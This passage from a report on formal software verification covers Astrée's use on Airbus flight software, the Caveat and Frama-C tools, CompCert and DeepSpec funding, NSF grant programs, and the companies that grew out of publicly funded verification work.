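Verification tools can have errors too. Cuoq (2011), in *We have a Csmith-proof framework*, reports that his team used C programs generated by Csmith to find errors in Frama-C, the CEA's platform for analyzing C programs, and then fixed them. At one point Csmith's programs stopped exposing errors in two of Frama-C's main parts, but two weeks later Yang improved Csmith and its programs exposed more.

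### Abstract interpretation and the Airbus flight controls

CompCert's guarantee applies only to programs that don't go wrong, and Astrée, a static analyzer from the ENS, can prove that a program doesn't. It uses abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. Analyzers based on this theory work with a simplified description of each variable's possible values, such as the ranges in the absolute-value example.

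Loops make this difficult. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* includes a program in which X starts at 5 and an endless loop keeps replacing it with 0.9 × X + 35. To find out whether X could become too large for the computer, an analyzer that uses ranges can reason like this:

1. After one pass X may be 5 or 39.5, so its range is 5 to 39.5. After two passes the range is 5 to 70.55. The upper end keeps creeping toward 350, so an analyzer that simply repeated this step might never finish.
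2. The analyzer therefore jumps to a larger range, say 5 to 100. One more pass from that range gives values up to 125, which lie outside it, so the guess fails.
3. It then tries 5 to 1,000. One more pass gives values between 39.5 and 935, all inside the range. X can therefore never leave it, however long the loop runs.

The jump is called widening. The final range is looser than necessary, but it is enough to prove that X never overflows.

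Looser ranges can also cause false alarms. Suppose a program records in B whether X is zero, and later divides by X only if B is false. An analyzer that stores separate ranges for X and B will report a possible division by zero, because its range for X still includes zero when B is false. Astrée avoids this by tracking which values of X go with each value of B.

Airbus needed an analyzer with very few false alarms. If 1 percent of the risky operations in a program cause false alarms, a program with 100,000 such operations leaves engineers with 1,000 false alarms to investigate. Airbus had worked with academics and two software companies in Daedalus, an EU project on static analysis. Mauborgne writes in *ASTRÉE* that Patrick Cousot claimed researchers could make an analyzer much more precise by specializing it for one class of programs. Work began in late 2001 on about 10,000 lines of avionics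 code.

In November 2003 Astrée analyzed the main flight control software of the Airbus A340, which had 132,000 lines of C. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC and proved that the program had no run-time errors, with no false alarms. The ENS team then extended Astrée to handle the A380's flight control code, which Cousot (2007) put at about a million lines. Airbus used it on that code at the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight. The ENS's account gives no alarm count or running time for the A380.

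### From 467 alarms to none

In *Astrée*, Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris describe analyzing a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

Many of the alarms came from one small routine that the program used repeatedly. Astrée overestimated its output so badly that an input range of roughly −5,000 to 6,700 gave an output range of −1 million to 1.4 million. When the program passed this result through the routine again, the range grew to the largest numbers the computer can store. Airbus could not fix this, but the ENS team found that Astrée was widening too often and added a setting to control it, which reduced the alarms to 327.

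Another group of alarms came from a routine that estimates values between the entries of a table. The routine divides by the difference between two neighboring entries. Astrée analyzed all the entries together, so it could not rule out a difference of zero, although each entry was well above the one before. The engineers added a hint that made Astrée analyze each position separately, and only 11 alarms remained.

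At least one of the 11 alarms was real. The program checked that two hardware readings were large enough and then divided by their sum. But it read the hardware again for the division, and by then the readings could have changed to zero. The engineers eventually eliminated all the alarms.

Delmas and Souyris conclude that engineers who are not experts in static analysis can reach zero false alarms. Their account suggests this was true only while the tool's developers were available to change it. They acknowledge a similar dependence on the business side, where the customer must reveal a great deal about its programs and the supplier must be ready to adapt the analyzer whenever those programs change.

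Airbus's use of Astrée on the A380 was also not yet routine. Delmas and Souyris wrote a few years later that the tool still had to move to Airbus's ordinary development teams, who would need an industrial version with guaranteed support. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, still listed the kind of proof Astrée produces among the techniques that Airbus was preparing for future use. Airbus's early analyses showed that the method worked on real flight software, but they probably replaced little of the work needed to certify that software.

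### Caveat, Frama-C and the end of some unit tests

Proof replaced tests at Airbus earlier with another public tool, the CEA's Caveat. It checks C functions against contracts like those that HACMS engineers wrote for whole components. Here are two simplified contracts, the first for the absolute-value function from the opening section:

```
absolute(x)
    requires:  x is not −2,147,483,648
    ensures:   the result is x or −x, and is not negative

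distance(a, b):  return absolute(a − b)
    requires:  a and b are each between 0 and 1,000
    ensures:   the result is between 0 and 1,000
```

To prove the second contract, a tool first shows that a − b lies between −1,000 and 1,000, so the subtraction cannot overflow and `absolute` receives an input its contract allows. By the first contract, the result is then either a − b or b − a and is not negative, so it lies between 0 and 1,000. The proof does not depend on the code inside `absolute`, so it remains valid if a programmer later rewrites that code, as long as the new code still satisfies the contract.

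*Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (1999) describes an early trial of Caveat on Airbus code, and the company began using the tool in development in 2002. Airbus engineers had been checking each function with unit tests, which run it by itself on selected inputs. For some of its most critical software, Airbus asked them to write a contract for each function during detailed design and then prove that the finished code satisfied it. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes the use of this method on a critical A380 application. The change affected only the design phase and the unit tests, so Airbus could introduce proof without reorganizing the rest of its development process.

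These proofs treated each function separately, with a stand-in for any other function it called, so they could miss cases where one programmer had misunderstood what another's function does. Airbus began work on proving groups of functions together to close this gap. Replacing unit tests with proofs also removed a way to catch compiler mistakes, because unit tests run the compiled program and the proofs cover only the C code. This gave Airbus a direct reason to be interested in CompCert.

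The CEA's later platform, Frama-C, combines several kinds of analysis that share one language for contracts. To replace Caveat at Airbus, its proof tool had to work with as little human help as possible. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) describes how the CEA worked with Airbus to raise the share of automatic proofs from 80% to 99%. If the number of proof obligations stayed the same, this left people a twentieth as many to handle. Airbus also built its own additions to Frama-C. Delmas, Duprat and colleagues worked with the CEA to develop one that checks coding rules, intended to replace a commercial product.

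### What the public paid for and what Airbus added

France's national research agency, ANR, and its predecessors funded these tools through a series of grants. Inria's *Grants and contracts* shows that Leroy's team had at least one grant for verified compilers or analyzers every year from 2005 to 2015.

| Project | Main tool | Period | Public grant | Companies listed as partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
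| Compcert | CompCert | 2005–2008 | | none |
| CAT | Frama-C | 36 months, from the 2005 program | €1,012,938 | none |
| U3CAT | Frama-C | 2008–2012 | | Airbus, Atos Origin, CS, Dassault Aviation, Sagem |
| Verasco | CompCert and a verified analyzer | 2011–2015 | €912,851 | Airbus |
| AstréeA | Astrée | 2011–2015 | €517,939 | Airbus |

The three known amounts add up to €2.4 million. They come from ANR's *Analyse de programmes C critiques embarqués (C Analysis Toolbox)*, *Formally-verified static analyzers and compilers* and *Static Analysis of Embedded Asynchronous Real-Time Software*. The total is not really comparable with the $103 million for HACMS, because the French institutes paid for the permanent staff separately.

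CompCert began with only public partners, which ANR's *Edition 2005 du programme Sécurité, Systèmes embarqués & Intelligence Ambiante* lists as Inria, the CNRS and CNAM (a public college). Airbus joined later, when there was already a working compiler to evaluate. As with seL4, public researchers took the early risk and industry became interested once the proof existed.

Airbus had a larger part in Astrée. It supplied real flight software, which few companies let academics see, and a clear standard of success, zero false alarms. One of its engineers coordinated AstréeA, a project to analyze programs that run several tasks at once. The project used 1.6 million lines of Airbus code. After four years, an earlier project could analyze all of that code, but with many alarms. Airbus also paid its engineers to investigate alarms and write contracts, though the amount is not public.

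Given its size and how much it spent on testing, Airbus could probably have afforded to build Astrée itself, but it would have needed people who already knew abstract interpretation well. Public institutions had employed the theory's inventors for more than 20 years before Airbus had a use for it. Once the ENS team had Airbus's code, it reached the A340 result in only about two years. Long-term public funding was therefore more important for the theory than for the tool, and having a demanding customer probably did more to make the tool precise than extra time would have.

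Dassault Aviation was also involved. Ledinot and Pariente report that the company had been studying formal methods since 1990, and they used Caveat and other provers on hand-written safety-critical code. But these were trials, and their account is partly a list of improvements the tools still needed.

### The tools in 2025 and 2026

All three tools have outlasted the grants in the table. CompCert's news page lists at least one new release every year from 2008 to 2026, and more than ten of those years came after Verasco ended. Some of this work is unavoidable upkeep, such as making CompCert work with Rocq 9.0 in the September 2025 release and with Rocq 9.1 in the February 2026 release. The German company AbsInt has shared the work since 2014, when it began selling CompCert under a license from Inria, so public salaries no longer pay for all of it.

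By 2025, according to Blazy, companies were using CompCert for emergency power generators and for navigation algorithms in flight control. Its most important approval came in early 2026, for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, regional turboprops made by a company that Airbus half owns. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* reports that, for the first time, a manufacturer could count the use of a compiler as evidence toward certifying critical avionics software. Under DO-178C and DO-333, a proof about the source code can now replace some tests of the machine code, even with the compiler's optimizations on. AbsInt did the work with guidance from Airbus. The approval came about 21 years after the first CompCert grant, and none of the grants lasted nearly that long.

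AbsInt also took over Astrée in 2009, under a license from the CNRS and the ENS, and now develops and sells it. Its customers pay for an analyzer that began with public money and get the guaranteed support that Airbus had asked for. The CEA, by contrast, still develops Frama-C as open-source software, although a separate company, TrustInSoft, sells analysis tools based on it. Frama-C therefore depends on the CEA's permanent staff and the projects they can attract. Anyone who wants to learn program proof, including readers of Blanchard's 2025 tutorial, can use it for free.

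## DeepSpec: US academic funding for software verified end to end

The French institutes could keep a tool's developers on staff for decades. Academic verification researchers in the United States depend more on competitive grants, many of them from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research. The NSF's Expeditions in Computing grants are among its largest in the field and are intended for ambitious work that a set of smaller grants could not cover. In December 2015, one of these grants began funding DeepSpec, a project to combine proofs about applications, compilers, operating systems and processors into a single proof.

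### The grant and the researchers

DeepSpec was to receive $10 million over five years, out of $30 million for a new NSF initiative, according to MIT CSAIL's *Team joins $10 million NSF grant to combat software bugs*. Andrew Appel of Princeton led DeepSpec, and the four universities divided the money. The University of Pennsylvania's share was $3,375,811, according to Grantome, a site that republishes NSF award data. Penn's award ran until November 30, 2021, almost a year longer than planned. The whole grant was about a tenth of what DARPA spent on HACMS.

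Each group brought tools it was already working on, which Pierce (2019), in *The Science of Deep Specification*, presented at a project workshop.

| University | Principal researchers | Main components |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Andrew Appel, Lennart Beringer | VST, for proofs about C programs; CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Coq |
| Penn | Benjamin Pierce, Stephanie Weirich, Steve Zdancewic | QuickChick, for random testing; specifications of two languages that compilers use internally |
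| Yale | Zhong Shao | CertiKOS, an operating-system kernel |
| MIT | Adam Chlipala | Kami, for verified processor designs |

### Why separate proofs did not fit together

The seL4 team had already met the problem that DeepSpec set out to solve. They tried compiling their kernel with the verified compiler CompCert, which should have extended the kernel's proof to the machine code. But the kernel proof used a definition of C written in Isabelle, while CompCert's proof used one written in Coq. The two definitions might disagree, especially where the kernel deliberately breaks the rules of standard C. The team therefore used a separate method to check the machine code from an ordinary compiler. In *Modular Verification for Computer Security*, Appel objects that this method is slow, requires trust in several more tools, and has to run again whenever anyone recompiles the kernel. He was promoting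 the use of the same definition in the same proof assistant for every proof.

The DeepSpec researchers wanted specifications that were rich, two-sided, formal and live (Appel, Beringer and colleagues, 2017, *The Science of Deep Specification*). A formal specification has an exact mathematical meaning. A live one has a machine-checked connection to the code that runs. Rockwell Collins's proof about its AAMP7 processor was not live in this sense, because reviewers compared the model with the microcode by eye.

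A rich specification describes the intended behavior in full. Appel's example is a C function that returns the smallest number in a list. A specification could require only that the result be no larger than any number in the list, but a function that always returned −2,147,483,648 would satisfy it. Also requiring the result to be in the list leaves only one right answer. Appel prefers to specify the function with a short program in Coq's own language that computes the minimum, because people can prove things about such a program far more easily than about C.

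A specification is two-sided if both its users and its implementers have relied on it in their proofs. If only one side has used it, it may be too vague or too strict for the other. Pierce's example is seL4's specification, which left some of the kernel's behavior open. The team later had to remove those choices before it could prove confidentiality.

Specifications like these let people divide the work. In 2015 four researchers verified the code that confirms who sent a message in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Appel and Beringer proved that the C code follows the published standards. Adam Petcher proved that the underlying method is secure, given a common assumption about its main component, and Katherine Ye proved that the standards and Petcher's version of the method describe the same function. This division meant that Petcher didn't have to reason about C, or Appel about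 probability.

### A server that returns the previous message

The researchers planned to finish with a verified web server. Their final theorem was to prove that if the server and CertiKOS were compiled with CompCert and the resulting bits were loaded into the memory of a processor built with Kami, the whole machine would behave as a short specification of the web server describes. In his slides, Pierce calls this a "single QED".

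They began with a simpler program, a "swap server", which gives each client the message that the previous client sent:

```
last := "bat"
repeat forever:
    receive a message m from some client
    send last to that client
    last := m
```

If one client sends "cat" and the next sends "dog", the first receives "bat" and the second receives "cat".

The real program, written in C, handles several connections at once, and messages may arrive late or in pieces, so it can't match the specification step by step. Suppose client 2 sends "dog" and client 1 then sends "cat", but "dog" takes longer to arrive. Client 1 receives "bat" and client 2 receives "cat", as if client 1 had gone first. This is acceptable because neither client can tell whether the network or the server caused that order. If both received "bat", the server would be wrong, because handling the clients one at a time can't produce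 that result in any order. The researchers call this requirement network refinement: clients using the C program over a network must observe only what they could also have observed with the simple specification.

Koh, Li and colleagues (2019) describe the proof in *From C to Interaction Trees*. In outline, it has four parts:

1. The top specification is the short program above, which handles one client at a time.
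2. A second specification describes what the C program does with several connections. The researchers wrote it as an interaction tree, which records the program's next action and, for every possible reply from outside, what the program does after that. They proved that this version network-refines the first.
3. Using VST, they proved that the C code behaves as the second specification describes. VST's rules are themselves proved correct for CompCert's definition of C, so the program proof and the compiler proof share that definition.
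4. When the server sends or receives data, it calls the operating system. The researchers assumed that CertiKOS handles these calls correctly.

They also used QuickChick to test the C program against the specification. The same approach could test an unverified web server, so a precise specification is useful even without a proof.

### What stayed unconnected

Koh and colleagues write that their result "falls short of our ultimate ambitions" because it stops at the operating system instead of reaching the transistors. The difficulty at that boundary was partly technical. According to the program for PLDI (2019), a conference on programming languages, VST and CertiKOS describe memory differently. VST tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, while CertiKOS describes the memory itself more concretely. The two also had no common language for messages between a program and the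 kernel.

Project members later extended VST so that proofs about programs could use CertiKOS's specifications of system calls. By 2021 they had verified a second server, which stores and retrieves values using part of HTTP, the web's standard protocol. For the server's network calls, they proved that the specification used for programs agrees with the one inside the kernel. This proof replaced part of the earlier assumption but did not verify the kernel's network code.

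In 2019, researchers at Yale and MIT were still working on linking CertiKOS to a processor. The MIT group joined software and processor proofs in a single theorem, but for a simple embedded device with its own compiler and no operating system. A theorem covering a web server, CertiKOS and a Kami processor remained a goal. After the grant ended, DeepSpec's home page described the project in the past tense but still called connecting its parts "our ambitious goal".

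Pierce told the 2019 workshop that DeepSpec was "not 'build a verified stack'" but a collection of tools that others could combine. That is a reasonable defense of the research but a generous standard for the grant, because the award's summary promised to concentrate on connecting components and named elections, cars and smartphones as applications. Most of the components predated the grant, so the connections are also the best measure of what the money added. By that measure, DeepSpec achieved perhaps half of its aim, on small programs.

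Other funders probably would not have paid for those connections. A company that sells a compiler or a kernel gains little from making its definition of C match another team's. But DeepSpec lacked the pressure that HACMS applied, since no Red Team was going to attack the web server. Academic researchers also earn more credit for a new technique than for spending the last few months of a project fitting its parts together.

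### The CertiKOS kernel

CertiKOS, the project's main operating system, is a kernel that can run other operating systems, such as Linux, inside it. Its proof divides the work differently from seL4's. *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers*, by Gu, Koenig and colleagues, treats a kernel as a stack of layers, each hiding its details from the layer above.

Appel gives a deliberately odd example of hidden details, a counter that stores two numbers, both starting at zero:

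```
inc:   x3 := x3 + 3,  x2 := x2 + 2
get:   return x3 − x2
```

After i calls of `inc`, x3 is 3i and x2 is 2i, so `get` returns i. Programs that use the counter need to know only that `get` returns the number of calls of `inc`. A programmer could replace the two numbers with one, and every proof about those programs would still hold. CertiKOS applies the same idea to parts of a kernel such as scheduling and memory management. The seL4 team had to prove certain facts for its whole kernel at once. Layers keep many facts of this kind local, although the two teams' costs are not directly comparable.

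By 2016 the Yale group had proved that CertiKOS keeps processes apart and that each guest system runs as if it had the machine to itself. Because the proof uses CompCert's definition of C, it extends to the machine code. Much of this work came too early to be credited to DeepSpec. Talks listed in PLDI's *Deep Specifications* (2018) cover later work on multicore processors and on tasks with strict deadlines. Shao and Ronghui Gu, first author on the layers paper, also founded the security company CertiK.

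### Courses, textbooks and people

The award's summary emphasized education because industry would need engineers who can write and use specifications. The project promised textbooks, online courses and a summer school for future teachers. The best-known result is *Software Foundations*, a free textbook series written in Coq, which checks students' proofs as they work through the exercises. The series began before the grant, but later volumes teach VST and QuickChick.

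At Yale, Shao rebuilt the operating systems course around CertiKOS and its layers, according to Yale Scientific's *In Pursuit of Bug Free Code* (2016). Students in such a course learn to state what each part of a system must do before they write it, which is useful even if they never prove a theorem.

Pierce's slides list 46 people who worked on DeepSpec besides the seven principal researchers. That is about 1 percent of the 5,000 or fewer formal methods experts thought to exist worldwide in 2006, though some of the 46 were already experts. These people and the textbooks may well remain useful longer than the software, because someone who learned to write proofs about CertiKOS can work on any system, for any employer, while the proofs themselves help only CertiKOS users.

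Some of the research on connecting proofs also continued. The NSF repository's page for *DeepSEA*, a language for writing verified system software, lists a paper by Joomy Korkut, Kathrin Stark and Appel on VeriFFI. VeriFFI lets people write a program partly in Coq and partly in C and combine the proofs of both parts.

### Smaller grants, then fewer programs

While DeepSpec was running, the NSF started Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF), which paired verification researchers with specialists in areas such as networks, operating systems and machine learning. The program's last call for proposals offered $10.5 million a year, slightly more than DeepSpec received in total. The NSF expected to divide this among about nine research projects, as well as seven to turn prototypes into usable tools and two to develop courses.

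The program therefore supported more people than DeepSpec but could not easily support another project like it. A research award could not exceed $1 million, a tenth of DeepSpec's budget, and the research had to advance both the theory of formal methods and the other field. An award for improving a tool could not exceed $150,000, which would pay one person for 7 to 13 months at the labor rates implied by the seL4 cost estimates.

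The call listed a February 2026 deadline, but the NSF archived it before then. HigherGov's *Formal Methods in the Field* (2025) gives the archive date as June 7, 2025. The NSF's page for the program lists no successor. The agency also archived its call for large computing projects, which had listed dates in 2025 and 2027.

In July 2025 the NSF combined much of its computing research into one call, *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025), with $280 million a year for up to 600 awards. Verification researchers can apply under its program for software and hardware foundations, but they no longer have money set aside for them and must compete with the rest of that field. Awards are again limited to $1 million over four years. Competition has probably increased too, because the NSF made 1,560 computing awards in fiscal 2025, down 28 percent from 2,178 two years earlier. It is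 unclear how much of that drop fell on verification. A separate program for AI, formal methods and mathematical reasoning focused more on mathematics than on software. It offered $5 million to $6 million in 2024, according to NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence, Formal Methods, and Mathematical Reasoning*.

Only the Expeditions program still offers enough money for a project of DeepSpec's size. NSF's *Expeditions in Computing (Expeditions)* (2026), published in August, offers up to $15 million over seven years. That is 7 percent more per year than DeepSpec had, before adjusting for inflation, but the two extra years would suit a project whose hardest work comes at the end. The call is open to any area of computing, though its examples are mostly about AI, robotics, hardware and networks. It drops an earlier option of extra funding to move results into practice. First-stage proposals were due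 on December 2, 2026, and a winning verification team would start work around the middle of 2028, more than six years after Penn's DeepSpec award ended.

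## Companies that grew out of publicly funded verification

Zhong Shao and Ronghui Gu drew on their experience with the CertiKOS kernel to found CertiK, a company that now mostly checks blockchain programs. People who worked on Atelier B, Frama-C and seL4 also started companies. Once the original public funding ended, these companies needed customers who would keep paying, and most found them in governments or industries with strict safety rules.

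Most of the details in the table come from the companies themselves. Galois's headcount comes from *Galois* on the jobs site Built In, and HENSOLDT Cyber's comes from its audited accounts. The list favors survivors because small companies that close quietly leave few records, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

| Company | Main public link | Founded | Staff | Owner or investors | Position in 2026 |
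|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galois | NSA and DARPA projects | 1999 | 157 | employees | trading |
| ClearSy | Atelier B | 2001 | about 140 | | trading |
| Praxis | Tokeneer, defense work | before 1997 | | Capgemini, through Altran | part of a larger group |
| AbsInt | Saarland University, Astrée, CompCert | 1998 | over 40 | private | trading |
| TrustInSoft | Frama-C | by 2019 | | private investors | trading |
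| Open Kernel Labs | NICTA | 2006 | | General Dynamics | absorbed in 2012 |
| Cog Systems | seL4 | 2014 | | Riverside Research | absorbed in 2025 |
| HENSOLDT Cyber | seL4 | by 2018 | 14 in 2023 | HENSOLDT group | unclear |
| Proofcraft | seL4 | 2021 | | | trading |
| CertiK | CertiKOS | 2018 | | private | trading |
| BedRock Systems | academic proof tools | 2017 | | venture capital | trading as BlueRock |
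| Runtime Verification | University of Illinois | 2010 | over 25 engineers | | trading |

### Galois and government contracts

Galois has relied largely on public contracts for more than 25 years. The company's *A History of Impact* names six clients, all part of the US government: DARPA, NASA, the intelligence community, and the departments of defense, energy and homeland security. Galois also works for industry.

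Galois keeps this research separate from selling products. When research could become a product, Galois may spin out a new business, such as the security company Tozny. Galois' *Spinning Out, Creating Impact* explains that research needs flexibility, while a product company has to move fast and commit to its customers' specific needs. Employees own Galois, so they share in the gains if a spin-out succeeds. Galois has also bought Adventium Labs, a Minneapolis company that does similar research.

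People move between the buyers and sellers in this small market. John Launchbury funded work on seL4 while at DARPA. By 2020 he was at Galois and on the board of the new seL4 Foundation.

Private customers are harder to win. Mike Dodds, principal scientist at Galois, argues in a company post (Galois, 2025) that many formal methods projects fail because the benefits don't justify the costs, not because clients are irrational. His admission is more credible because Galois sells such projects. AI could lower the costs, and Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to verify infrastructure code in person-days instead of person-years. But its funding comes from RAND, a nonprofit research organization, rather than from the infrastructure's owners.

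### ClearSy and Praxis

The engineers who had turned Atelier B into an industrial tool founded ClearSy on January 1, 2001. The company gave academics a free version of the tool in 2004 and released a free version of Atelier B 4.0 in 2008, so licenses are unlikely to be its main income.

Much of ClearSy's work is railway engineering. Siemens, for example, hired the company to write safety software for the Roissy airport shuttle. ClearSy's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* gives figures for two programs that add up to about 237,000 lines of safety-critical Ada and 75,000 proofs. Other accounts of the project give much lower totals, perhaps because they cover only one program or an earlier version.

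ClearSy also sells its own equipment. According to ClearSy's *Historical Background*, its first system for controlling platform doors went into service on Line 13 of the Paris Métro in 2006. The company later equipped 12 stations on that line and won similar work in São Paulo and Stockholm. Outside the railways, it has modeled how Peugeot cars work and designed nuclear plant controls for the electricity company EDF. ClearSy still builds its systems with B, a method based on proof.

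Praxis, which rebuilt Tokeneer for the NSA, also worked for customers in several industries who had to meet demanding standards. Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* describes three such projects. An instrument that shows when a helicopter can safely operate from a ship had to meet a British defense standard. A security system for smartcards was built to the top level of ITSEC, a European forerunner of the Common Criteria. The mission computer of Lockheed's C-130J transport aircraft came under the aviation standard DO-178B.

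Praxis also offered a warranty on the correctness of its software, a practice its business partner AdaCore called unusual. With a warranty, the maker accepts part of the cost of its errors and can charge the customer for taking on that risk.

Altran, an engineering group with about 18,000 employees, had owned Praxis since 1997, according to Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers. Altran later merged Praxis with another of its businesses to form Altran Praxis. ATC Network's *Altran Praxis launches to deliver embedded and critical systems* lists software for iFACTS, a British air traffic control system, among the new company's main projects. Capgemini, a larger consulting group, bought Altran in 2020. The former Praxis business is now a tiny part of Capgemini, and outsiders can't easily tell how much proof work it still does.

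### AbsInt and TrustInSoft

AbsInt and TrustInSoft are closer to ordinary software companies, because customers buy their tools and run them themselves.

Reinhard Wilhelm and five of his students at Saarland University founded AbsInt. The company built up its business with its own tools before taking on French ones. Its tool aiT calculates the longest time a program can take to finish a task. Airbus has used aiT since 2002, so it was already a customer when AbsInt licensed Astrée in 2009. AbsInt's timeline dates its first sales of CompCert to 2015, a year later than some accounts.

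Bosch bought a worldwide license for Astrée in 2018, according to AbsInt. Six years earlier, at the end of the EU's DEPLOY project, Bosch had found Event-B promising but not ready for full deployment. Astrée proves less than a full Event-B development can, but engineers can use it without writing a specification or a series of refinements. Bosch's purchase suggests that a private company will pay for a limited proof if the tool automates most of it.

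Safety rules also help sell the tools. AbsInt's *Company profile* recommends them for meeting standards such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft, and the company sells kits that help customers qualify the tools for certification. By 2023, half of AbsInt's employees had worked there for at least 20 years, which shows that a private company can also provide the continuity that French institutes provide through permanent jobs.

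Fabrice Derepas, Benjamin Monate and Pascal Cuoq from the CEA led the creation of TrustInSoft. CEA-List's *Trustinsoft, quality and security for C & C++ software* explains that the company's products use Frama-C. That platform is free, so TrustInSoft has to earn its money from what it adds.

TrustInSoft (2019) announced €5 million in new investment, led by a French cybersecurity fund. That is about five times the public grant for CAT, an early Frama-C project, although the grant did not cover the CEA's permanent staff. Formal methods remain the core of the product, according to CIE's *TrustInSoft announces AI-powered advancements in April 2026 release* (2026). The new version uses AI to write stand-ins for missing parts of a program. It also uses formal methods to analyze how thoroughly tests exercise each decision in the code, so part of the product now supports testing instead of replacing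 it.

### The companies around seL4

Open Kernel Labs made its money from OKL4, an unverified relative of seL4. OKL4 ran on Qualcomm's phone chips and Apple's iOS devices. General Dynamics, a US defense contractor, bought the company for an undisclosed amount of cash (General Dynamics, 2012). By then Open Kernel Labs' software was on more than 1.6 billion devices, according to GovConWire's *General Dynamics acquires Open Kernel Labs* (2012).

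General Dynamics took over Open Kernel Labs' business in 2012, and the Australian office closed after that, Sadler reports. But Larry Marshall of CSIRO later told Australian senators that the company had "closed its doors in 2012", as quoted by microkerneldude. Marshall also said that Qualcomm paid only a one-off fee. If so, phone sales brought in no continuing income that could have supported the proofs.

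The release of seL4 as open-source software in 2014 let other companies build on the verified kernel without paying for it. Carl Nerup started Cog Systems that year to sell secure software for connected devices. Daniel Potts, a former vice president of Open Kernel Labs, was its chief executive for a time. In March 2025 Riverside Research, a nonprofit that works on national security, bought Cog, according to Washington Technology's *Riverside Research acquires secure hardware provider* (2025). The seL4 Foundation reports that Riverside has continued Cog's work with seL4 and serves the US Defense Department and intelligence agencies.

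HENSOLDT Cyber began working with Data61 in 2018 (HENSOLDT 2018). It paid for seL4's port to RISC-V and for the machine-code proof on that architecture. It also built its operating system, TRENTOS, on seL4 and designed it for its own RISC-V processor.

HENSOLDT Cyber's audited accounts, *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2023*, show accumulated losses of €20.1 million by the end of 2023, when shareholders had put in about €21.9 million. The company lost €3.6 million on revenue of €1.2 million in 2022. In 2023, revenue rose to €4.8 million, staff costs fell by more than half, and the company made a profit of €357,000. At the end of that year, other companies in the HENSOLDT defense group owed it €2.8 million, while outside customers owed it only €27,000, which suggests that the group had become its main customer.

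HENSOLDT Cyber showed that private investors would finance a strong proof, but its sales had not repaid them by the end of 2023. The proof is therefore weak evidence of a market for such work.

Proofcraft sells verification projects, support, training and consulting. Gerwin Klein, June Andronick and Rafal Kolanski, who had led the verification of the seL4 kernel, founded it in 2021, the same year that CSIRO said a company based on seL4 was infeasible in Australia. In 2022 Proofcraft's *seL4 verification roadmap* marked each part of the planned work as funded or waiting for money. On 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft had funding to prove the kernel's invariants, but not to complete the two refinement proofs or the security proofs.

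Britain's NCSC supported the seL4 work on Arm, and Proofcraft has since proved the kernel's correctness, integrity and confidentiality on AArch64, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. Proofcraft is also a partner in the DARPA project described in Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*. The company was still in business in 2026, but governments have paid for much of its known work on seL4.

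### Companies that changed markets

CertiK moved from operating systems to smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold or transfer money automatically. Smart contracts are often short and hard to change after release, and an attacker who finds an error can steal the money at once. Proving a smart contract correct is therefore likely to take less work and be worth more than doing the same for most other software.

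CertiK sells audits, continuous monitoring and a verification tool called Spoq, and has presented research on Spoq at academic conferences. According to a paid advertisement on the CBS News website, CertiK has more than 65 percent of the world market for blockchain audits, and its audits combine formal verification, AI and human review. An audit customer therefore doesn't necessarily get a proof.

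An audit also can't show whether the people behind a project are honest. CertiK drew heavy criticism after it audited a stablecoin project that turned out to have links to Huione, an illicit marketplace. Even so, in February 2026 CoinDesk considered CertiK a credible candidate for a multibillion-dollar stock market listing, though the company had no concrete plan for one.

Grigore Roșu founded Runtime Verification at the University of Illinois. Most of the clients it now names are blockchain projects, though NASA is also on the list. The company offers formal proof alongside audits, design reviews and automated testing, according to its *We love formal methods*. It also offers data for training language models and helps clients control AI agents.

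In 2020 BedRock Systems launched a hypervisor, which is software that runs several operating systems on one machine and keeps them apart. The company called it the first commercial foundation for "formally secured computing". In 2022 it was working with the US Army on a demonstration for aviation and missile systems. It has since changed its name to BlueRock, and by 2026 it described its main product as a platform for monitoring and controlling AI agents. It released its hypervisor, NOVA, as open-source software.

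The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) calls NOVA "specified and proven correct". BlueRock's own *Formal Guarantees about Real Software* makes a narrower claim, reporting proofs of parts of the company's software, including NOVA. Work on the proofs also continues outside BlueRock. *Neurosymbolic C++ Verification using Rocq* (Beringer, Haag and colleagues, 2026) presents NOVA as a verification target for a newer company, SkyLabs AI. Lennart Beringer was previously one of DeepSpec's principal researchers at Princeton.

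### Strong proofs and public customers

AbsInt, TrustInSoft and CertiK appear to depend least on public customers. Most of what they sell either looks for particular kinds of error or combines proof with other methods. ClearSy and Proofcraft, which offer proofs of functional correctness, work mainly for governments, public operators and their suppliers. CompCert is an exception to this pattern because its proof is very strong and private aircraft makers use it. But those manufacturers have to satisfy a regulator, and a verified compiler can replace some of the tests they would otherwise need.

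BedRock had no comparable rule to help it. Cloud companies could buy an unverified hypervisor or build their own, and no regulator gave them credit for choosing a verified one. This may help explain why BedRock moved to another product, though it also had a newer, faster-growing market to pursue.

Selling services helped ClearSy and Proofcraft because a verified product needs more work whenever its owner changes it. Few customers can use a proof tool without help, so licenses alone would bring in little. Cryspen, a newer verification company, also sells services but still needed public money to develop a product. Cryspen's *EIC Transition* (2026) announced that the company won a European Innovation Council grant in June 2026 to build a verification toolkit for software developers.

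## Verification that companies paid for themselves

Cryspen needed a public grant to develop its product, but Intel, AMD, Microsoft and Amazon, which are much larger, have paid to verify parts of their own products because they expected it to save them money. These cases are the strongest evidence against the claim that markets rarely sustain this work.

### The Pentium division bug

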